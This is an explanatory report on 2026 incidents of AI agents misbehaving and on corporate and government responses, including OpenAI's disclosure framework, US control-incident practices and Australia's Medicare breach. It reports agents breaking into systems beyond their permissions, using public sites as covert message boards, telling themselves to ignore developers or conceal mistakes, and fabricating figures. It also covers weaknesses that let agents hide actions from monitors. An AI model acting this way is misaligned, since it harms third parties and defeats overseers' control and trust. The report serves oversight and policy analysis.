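OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misconduct by its AI after outsiders revealed a case it had kept to itself. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the site as a message board in the spring. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

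OpenAI officials had known about the activity. The company said it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI had acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

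OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework covers behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This is broader than the US agencies' definition of a control incident, so it may cover a model that invents figures for a user even if the model has not got past any control. However, OpenAI does not promise to publish every odd output.

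Any employee may flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and publish it, and assign it to one of three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It allows 12 business days for a case that needs a minor investigation.
- A larger investigation has no fixed deadline.

An employee who thinks a case should be published but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and it no longer intends to wait until it has fixed the behaviour. Each report is to include what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the incident and what the company will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

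### The first six reports

Two of the first six cases concerned summaries that models write so they can continue long tasks. An unreleased model in the Astra family inserted instructions to itself in 27 of these summaries, including instructions to ignore messages from its developers. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the model told itself in one summary to feel "no obligation to be subservient". During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes.

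Two other cases began with ordinary questions. One model was asked for earnings figures for a California county. It used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the data and made up the figures. Another model found the correct answer to a question about large lakes but had no web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

Agents in the remaining two communicated in ways their tasks did not allow. In one, they used Artifactory as a message board. In the other, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared a workbook through public websites.

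Forlini judged none of these as serious as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. In October OpenAI reported more agents that had weakened the controls on them, and in November it described one that had tried to work around its limits, according to Kovacs (2026), *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*.

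Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, so the deadlines would be a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI had discovered the Astra case on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and the GPT-5.6 Sol case on 9 July. At least three of the other cases dated from 25 May, 114 days before publication, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

### Who decides what OpenAI discloses

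The main criticism is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. Forlini points out that the framework is voluntary, so the company can still conceal a case. An overruled employee can appeal only to other people at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot tell how many cases the company has examined but not published.

Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, said in Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that the industry has no explicit disclosure standards, and that the company was disclosing its findings voluntarily because it thought they were important to share. OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it isn't sure how significant a case is. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI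 discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

This reply explains why OpenAI wrote its own rules, but not why outsiders should trust it to apply them. The wiki case, for example, would fit the new definition, which does not require a security breach. But OpenAI's earlier reason for not disclosing the case was that it resembled behaviour already reported, and OpenAI would still be the one to judge such similarity.

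The slow track is the larger weakness. Fried and Sabin report that it will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, and that legal and security obligations can delay the details further. There is a good reason to wait, because publishing a flaw before the affected organisation has fixed it could invite more attacks. But OpenAI has set firm deadlines only for cases that mostly concern itself, which leaves out the cases most likely to have harmed others. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Private notice lets those organisations protect themselves, but it does not let outsiders judge the overall pattern.

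The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported cases months after they happened. OpenAI has at least published deadlines that people can hold it to.

### Embedded outside evaluators

An evaluator working inside an AI company could check some of what the company chooses to report. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a proposal to slow AI development that included embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month also called for outside auditors.

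OpenAI had already tried a version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

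They found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

In three weeks, the two outside evaluators found serious gaps that OpenAI had not closed. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so the expanded system may not have the same weaknesses. The October replay could not have revealed a weakness of this kind, because it contained only what the July agents did.

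OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The terms let OpenAI redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, did not let the two groups independently disclose the redactions. The groups said they expected greater transparency in future.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of how to avoid monitoring would help an attacker and might teach future models to do it. Companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. But if evaluators can't say what a company removed, outsiders have little protection against a company that removes too much.

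The pilot ended a month before Altman made his promise, so it does not show that OpenAI has kept it. Anthropic's agreement to give METR access to staff and transcripts also came before Amodei's proposal, and it concerned an investigation of past incidents. Both companies have shown they can admit outsiders for a particular purpose. To keep the September pledges, they would need to have evaluators in place while training new models and give them enough freedom to report what they find.

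## The response of the United States, July to December 2026

Federal officials left most decisions about these incidents to the laboratories. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safeguards. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents. Most of the binding rules written specifically for AI developers came from the states.

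### Before the agents start

The agencies arranged the ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. An invented case shows who does what at each stage. A laboratory plans to run 200 copies of an unreleased agent over a weekend. Each copy has to speed up a slow database program and can reach only one machine outside its sandbox, a server that supplies software packages.

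Most of the work comes before the run. Under the first practice, on technical controls, the laboratory's engineers give the agents only the access that the task requires and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway. Where possible, they use machines that they discard after one run. This matters because agents could leave notes on OpenAI's package service for others that started days later. The engineers also block channels that agents could use to coordinate. NIST, NSA and CISA are particularly concerned about channels through which an agent could copy a model or run one unmonitored. The researcher in charge writes instructions that state the limits of the task.

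Under the second practice, which concerns people, the laboratory agrees on a severity scale, rehearses its response, opens a channel for reports from outsiders and brings in independent auditors. In the example, senior leaders read a risk assessment on Friday and decide whether the risk is acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, according to the National Law Review, so they need not do this every weekend.

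One instruction under the first practice affects all the others. Engineers should design their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This matters because laboratories run so many agents. Suppose a sandbox has a one in 10,000 chance of failing to hold an agent. If 10,000 agents run in such sandboxes and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets out is

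1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

If each agent also had to defeat a second, unrelated barrier with the same failure rate, the chance would fall to about 0.01%. But this holds only if the barriers are separate. If both depend on the package server, an agent that takes over the server defeats both. And if agents can tell one another what they find, one that gets through can help others do the same.

A laboratory that follows this instruction must treat an agent's discovery of a zero-day as foreseeable. It may not know which flaw the agent will find, but it should have decided in advance how to limit the damage.

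### Detecting and stopping the agents

At 2:00 on Saturday morning, one of the agents finds a login that an engineer left on the package server. It uses the login to reach the internet and starts running its tests on a university's computers, which are faster than its own.

Under the third practice, the laboratory monitors the model, the harness, the machine and the network once it has defined each agent's boundary. The agencies also suggest canaries, decoys that an agent would normally touch only if it had gone out of bounds, such as a fake password left on the server. If an agent tries the password, staff can take the alert more seriously than one about unusual traffic, because harmless work would rarely set it off.

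The fourth practice is to protect the monitors. Agents must not be able to alter monitors or logs, and staff should treat anything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor reading it. The monitor is often another AI model, and carefully worded text might cause it not to flag what the agent did.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that laboratories had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because researchers have too much data to read. Federal agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test cyber controls before use. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, interprets the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone, which is broader than the recommendation he quotes.

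The response stage covers the fifth and sixth practices, on evidence and shutdown. At 2:06, the laboratory's software shuts down the agent and pauses the other 199 without waiting for a person. The on-call engineer then revokes the stolen login and looks for anything that would let later agents back in. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want shutdown policies to cover cases where a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it. On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had let an evaluation continue after an alert.

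Before rebuilding anything, the engineer also has to save the evidence, including the model, the test environment, the logs and a record of the actions that the harness refused. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes such incidents to a chain of causes, from choices made in training to the conditions an agent encountered, and the developer holds much of the information needed to trace that chain.

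Investigators then check whether similar agents did the same thing. The agencies want people to verify the main facts, and a model from a different family to cross-check the analysis. METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack that the same model took part in.

### Recovering and reporting

The seventh practice is to keep the agents stopped until the laboratory has verified that its containment works. Engineers rebuild the systems from copies they know to be clean, fix or report the flaw, and test the monitors and shutdown mechanisms. They also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, as OpenAI did with the July attack. In the example, the laboratory's leaders meet on Wednesday, decide whether to restart, and record the risk they accept.

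Recovery is more complicated if the incident happened during training. Suppose the agent's tests on the university's computers earned it a high score. If the laboratory keeps a version of the model trained on that score, it has rewarded the break-in. But penalizing the model could teach it to hide what it does, a risk METR described. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which avoids both problems.

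The last three practices cover reporting, which starts while the response is still under way. On Saturday, the laboratory calls the university, which may need to change its own passwords. It also notifies the owner of any system that the agent only passed through, and gives the victims' security staff a timeline and transcripts. Next it makes any reports that the law requires, then voluntarily tells specialist centres at NIST and the NSA what the agent did without authority and why. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses. Finally, the laboratory publishes what it can, as early as feasible.

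The ninth practice, notifying government, therefore combines two activities that NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others to learn from one another. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. Laboratories following the practices would share information by choice and report incidents only where some other law requires it.

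### What the practices leave voluntary

The practices mainly address developers and evaluators, but may also apply to companies that use such agents. A laboratory can ignore all ten without breaking any law. The National Law Review's contributors still expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This would give the practices some force, but often only after an agent had done harm and the victim had found out whose agent it was.

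Lawsuits could also discourage openness. The same lawyers note that the agencies do not mention legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers confidential. They advise companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. A company that does so may be slower to give a victim the timeline and transcripts that the eighth practice recommends.

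Existing law requires some reporting, but the duty often falls on the victim. State breach-notification laws generally require a business to tell people if an intruder takes certain personal information it holds about them. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. In the example, the university might have to notify its students while the laboratory had no equivalent duty. The main federal computer-crime statute covers intentional access without authorisation, so it is awkward to apply to a company whose agent acted without instruction.

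### The organisations that agents break into

Parnes, who objected to the exclusion of hijacked agents, complains more broadly that the practices leave victims exposed. Parnes also criticises the agencies for neglecting the identities and credentials that agents use to enter systems, and warns that victims may learn of incidents too late. Anthropic took months to find its January incident, which supports the warning about delay.

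The eighth practice could help victims a great deal, because few victims of ordinary hackers receive a transcript of the attacker's reasoning. But it only helps once the laboratory has noticed what its agent has done. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises organisations to check whether they could reconstruct such an intrusion from their own logs. It also suggests that anyone buying a model ask who tests it and how the contract divides liability. The advice to buyers is sensible, but it would not have helped the university in the example, which had never bought anything from the laboratory.

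There is still a good case for starting with developers, who can stop the agent and any others like it. A laboratory that repairs its sandbox protects every organisation its agents might otherwise have reached. Victims mostly need ordinary security, and NIST and CISA already publish a great deal about it. In May, CISA and the NSA had also joined foreign agencies in advising organisations that use agents, as Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes.

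Victims also have no single place to ask whose agent was responsible. The agencies want each laboratory to accept reports from outsiders, but a victim that doesn't know which laboratory to contact would have to write to all of them. In July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was dealing with until OpenAI contacted it.

### NIST's workshop report

In November, NIST published its report on a workshop it held on 14 May with more than 400 participants. They met before the summer's disclosures, so their concerns weren't a reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

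Participants doubted that the usual methods of containing an intruder would work on an agent. Security staff often isolate the affected computer, but an agent may be using several connected services, so isolating one machine might not stop it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted more work on revoking credentials and on containing agents based on their permissions. They also expected investigations to be difficult, because a model may behave differently when someone tries to reproduce an incident.

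Evidence may also be hard to get, because the model's developer, a cloud company and a reseller may each hold part of the record, and the customer may have no right to see it. Workshop participants recommended contracts that guarantee audits, timely notice and access to evidence. However, keeping every prompt and output also means keeping any private information in them, and MeriTalk reports that participants identified this conflict but did not resolve it.

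The report records expert opinion and plans, and does not test which measures work. NIST's general guide to incident response dates from 2004. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the guide as covering every organisation's response team, so the planned revision could give victims some of what Parnes finds missing. NIST also plans guidance on logging and information sharing, and a group where practitioners can compare experience.

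### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is about who in a company checks its safeguards, while the October practices are about how staff run them. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The companies made four commitments:

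- They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both and oversee repairs.

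The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories acknowledged that its measures could later become law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

Developers mostly assess their own safeguards, and the commitment to outside auditors addresses that weakness. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor, limit what it sees and still keep the promise. OpenAI's agreements with METR and Redwood Research show how much an audit depends on such terms. Critics cited by Johnson worry instead that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups when they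 could hire established security firms. An audit of agents needs both kinds of expertise, since security firms know more about intrusions and METR and Redwood know more about why models misbehave.

The accord also reaches suppliers only through their customers. Anthropic's supplier Irregular, for instance, did not sign it.

### The change from "AI" to "SI"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his reason: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." The White House added that the new name better conveys what the technology can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports that the order was also meant to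 improve public opinion of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

The order applies the term "superintelligence" to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it includes a program that recommends films. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system far more capable than any human.

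Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old terms. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Differing terms could be a nuisance for a laboratory that has to report the same event to several authorities.

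### Federal inquiries

Some federal bodies can compel companies to answer questions about what went wrong in July, which voluntary guidance cannot do. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI's part in the break-in.

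On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The appointment gave him a prominent role in AI policy but did not by itself give anyone new powers over the laboratories.

The inquiries could be useful if they examine the decision to continue the evaluation after the June alert, a decision that was outside METR's remit. In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed a more permanent arrangement. His bill would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, but the board would have no power to regulate. The proposal resembles the accident-investigation model that a critic of OpenAI's agreement with METR had suggested.

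### State laws on incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from using models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

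The California definition is much narrower than the definition of a control incident. It covers certain deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, so a company could plausibly argue that the break-in did not qualify. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it, which leaves more room to dispute incidents that begin in evaluations.

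New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The two laws show that a state can impose reporting deadlines on developers, but a short deadline is of little use if the definition of an incident leaves out most of what agents have done.

### Whether the rules should be binding

The Trump administration's main argument against binding rules is that they would slow American companies down. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms offered to the companies on the day of the accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". There is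 also a technical argument for flexibility, which is that a statute prescribing today's sandboxes might soon require outdated ones. The three agencies expect new methods to keep changing the details of their own practices.

Supporters of binding rules include OpenAI, which called for mandatory national regulation in September. A company that spends weeks repairing its test systems may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and a common rule reduces that disadvantage. A large company may also find such rules easier to afford than its smaller competitors. At NIST's workshop, Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI incident documentation practice* (2026) argued that a mandatory repository under federal oversight would provide validated, first-hand reports.

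The incentives to report explain why promises may not be enough. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company R in lost business and reputation. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that someone else reveals the incident, in which case the company loses R and a further D for having hidden it. On cost alone, disclosure is the better choice only when

p > R / (R + D)

If R is $10 million and D is $30 million, the company gains from disclosing only if the chance of exposure is above 25%. Victims often don't notice these agents, so the real chance may be lower. A $1 million fine for concealment, California's maximum for one violation, would reduce the threshold only to about 24%. Reducing it to 5% would require a $160 million fine. A reporting law with small penalties might therefore change little, although companies don't decide on cost alone and a legal duty gives employees a stronger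 reason to object to concealment.

The objection that rules would slow development applies much more to rules on how laboratories build and test models than to rules on reporting. A laboratory can report an incident within days and carry on with its other work. The Senate is already considering a narrow reporting bill, which would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. A wider duty would need a definition of an incident closer to the agencies' own. It would also need to specify how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported, a decision the agencies have deferred.

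## The responses of Australia, other governments and international bodies, May to December 2026

On 1 May 2026, before any laboratory had disclosed a break-in by its own agents, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The guidance describes five kinds of risk. The dangers CISA (2026) highlights in its notice include agents that gain more access than intended, behaviour that nobody designed, and difficulty establishing who is accountable for an agent's actions.

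The agencies advise organisations to favour reversibility and containment over efficiency. For example, an agent that clears out old customer records could move them to an archive for a month before deleting them. This takes more storage and time, but lets the organisation undo a mistake. Such an archive might have helped PocketOS, which lost a database to an agent in ordinary commercial use.

The guidance is for organisations that choose to use agents. It offers much less to an organisation attacked by someone else's agent, as the Australian government was seven weeks later.

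### The agent in the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, has a website where the public can request Medicare statistics. In June an OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

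Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal that let it run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

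The agent also copied unpublished health statistics, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). These were totals, and neither OpenAI nor the government found signs that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. Some of the information later became publicly available, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press.

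This was a control incident by the US agencies' definition, since nobody had told the agent to break in and it had met refusals on the way. The harm was small, but the case is important because this agent had been asked for a statistic, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on hacking. More care in cyber evaluations would therefore not have prevented it. Persistence is a plausible explanation, because the agent attacked the portal only after failing to get data elsewhere.

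Infobae reports that investigators called the incident the first autonomous hack of a government website. Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI, so there may have been earlier hacks that no one has found. By September the Australian government knew that OpenAI's agents had entered at least four of its sites.

The portal was also old. In June, cybersecurity agencies from the same five countries had advised organisations to isolate systems that did not need to be exposed and to deal with unsupported ones, according to Cyber Daily. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory* to its departments warns that advanced AI makes known flaws, old systems and weak routine security more dangerous, and calls the result a "vulnerability storm".

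### From OpenAI's discovery to the prime minister's announcement

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI notified the government on 10 September. The released documents put the breach at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Measured in Australian time, the delay was just under 83 days.

For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. About a week before it did so, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It is unclear whether Altman knew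 of the breach when they met.

OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public about security flaws. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and didn't notice the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim on Monday 14 September, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and three national bodies responsible for cybersecurity or AI safety learned of the flaw nine days after the email. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

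OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and it could easily have found a better address for a message to a national government. But the government's delay would have mattered more during an ongoing attack. The July attack spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less time than Services Australia took to open the email.

OpenAI apologised for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and admitted that it should have responded better. It also promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

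### The October hearing

Australia's parliament set up a committee on AI in August, before the government knew of the breach. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the breach should not have happened and that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. The company had since told New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion. The state's premier said an OpenAI agent had entered a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

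Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This result is useful evidence, though an earlier Anthropic search had missed a set of transcripts.

Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that whether to report was currently up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In the Medicare case, this discretion allowed OpenAI to decide when to tell the government, whom to write to and how to describe what had happened.

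The committee sent early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would have little effect on a company that trains its models elsewhere, even if its agents can reach many Australian systems.

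### The 18 recommendations

On 10 November, Albanese released 18 recommendations from a rapid review by government agencies and accepted all of them. He did not release the review itself, including the findings behind the recommendations, and suggested that national security was the reason.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the most relevant recommendations. Under Recommendation 3, the government would consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 covers ways to encourage prompt reporting, including of near misses. Under Recommendation 8, officials would consider changes to the criminal law.

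The rest deal mostly with the government's own weaknesses. They propose stronger basic defences, AI training for staff and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Officials responsible for national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the emergencies those plans cover.

Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Companies that develop the most advanced models would have to secure them throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and report incidents to the government quickly. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks, give independent evaluators access, and adapt as standards change. The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find enough qualified people for such work, according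 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

None of this was law by early December. The recommendation is only that officials consider criminal penalties, although some headlines said that Australia would create them. In September, a junior minister hoped to introduce a bill before the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce it in 2027. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June breach would have broken the proposed rules, he did not answer directly.

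The parliamentary committee's final report made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirements through AI safety institutes in other countries. This option partly addresses the objection about companies that train elsewhere, but it depends on the cooperation of governments that may not want such rules.

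### Why the criminal law fits these cases badly

If a person had broken into the Medicare portal in the same way, the police would probably have had a straightforward case. Serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind (mens rea) as well as a prohibited act. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A court cannot convict an agent, because it is not a person. The people at OpenAI who set the task wanted a figure for spending on medicines, and nothing suggests they knew about the break-in while it was happening.

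Under the same code, a court can still attribute intent to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI's culture tolerated break-ins of this kind, and loose supervision of experiments is some way short of that.

Three hypothetical engineers each run an agent that enters a hospital's computers. The first notices the intrusion and lets it continue because the results are useful. The second knows that similar agents have broken into other systems but doesn't check the network before the run. The third takes every reasonable precaution, but the agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about. An offence based on intent has a fair chance of covering the first engineer but would probably miss the second, though most people would blame both. Few would blame the third.

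*Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) discusses who should be legally responsible as AI becomes more autonomous. The review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The court would examine the company's precautions and would not need to find that anyone wanted the break-in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke made the argument with a gun analogy, saying that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

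Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Bribery is a crime that a person commits, so a court knows what the company should have prevented. But when an agent causes harm, there may be no underlying crime because no one had the necessary intent, so a statute would have to define "harmful conduct". The Medicare breach would count if the definition used the physical acts from existing computer offences without the mental element, but probably not if it required serious damage.

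"Reasonable steps" would also need to be defined. Courts might look to published standards such as the ten US practices, even though these are voluntary. If the Medicare incident were prosecuted, the prosecutor could point out that OpenAI staff had already noticed agents using the internet in forbidden ways in May. OpenAI could reply that it had seen no agent attack a government website. A court might reasonably accept this defence for June, but it would be weak for anything that happened after the break-in at Hugging Face.

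According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Australia would be the first country to make AI companies liable on these terms. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because he says AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The review's wording refers to companies, and a company convicted of a crime is generally just fined again. To meet Walsh's objection, parliament would have to make executives personally liable as well.

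Reports differ on whether the June breach was illegal under existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. The Associated Press, as relayed by Arab48, considered the matter unclear, which is the safer description. The Australian Federal Police told parliament it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. No court or prosecutor appears to have tested the question.

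### Protection for companies that report

Criminal penalties may discourage companies from promptly reporting an agent's break-in, because the report would give the authorities the evidence they need to punish the company. Australia already limits how regulators may use some of the information that companies give its cyber agencies after an attack, and recommendation 4 suggests similar protection for AI developers. The parliamentary committee agrees, and proposes that regulators should not be able to base a penalty on what a company was required to report about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently.

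Some invented figures show how much difference this could make. Suppose the penalty is $20 million for a break-in and another $10 million for hiding one. Without protection, a company that reports pays $20 million. A company that stays silent pays $30 million if the authorities find out, which happens with chance p. Reporting costs less on average only when

p > 20/30 ≈ 67%

Now suppose the authorities can't use the report, and have a one in four chance of proving the case by other means. Reporting then costs $5 million on average, and it is the cheaper choice when

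p > 5/30 ≈ 17%

To achieve the same result without protection, the government would have to raise the penalty for hiding a break-in from $10 million to $100 million. The example leaves out damage to reputation, which protection does not reduce.

Protection lets some careless companies escape punishment by reporting promptly. That seems acceptable for a minor breach like the one in June, when the government mainly wants to learn about the flaw. It is harder to justify if an agent has shut down a hospital. Parliament could exclude the most serious incidents from the protection, but companies would then have less reason to report them than to report minor ones.

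### India's notice and the victims' clock

In October, India's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, issued a notice about organisations whose systems agents had entered while the agents were being tested. None of the organisations had detected the intrusions. Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic first contacted in July had not detected theirs either.

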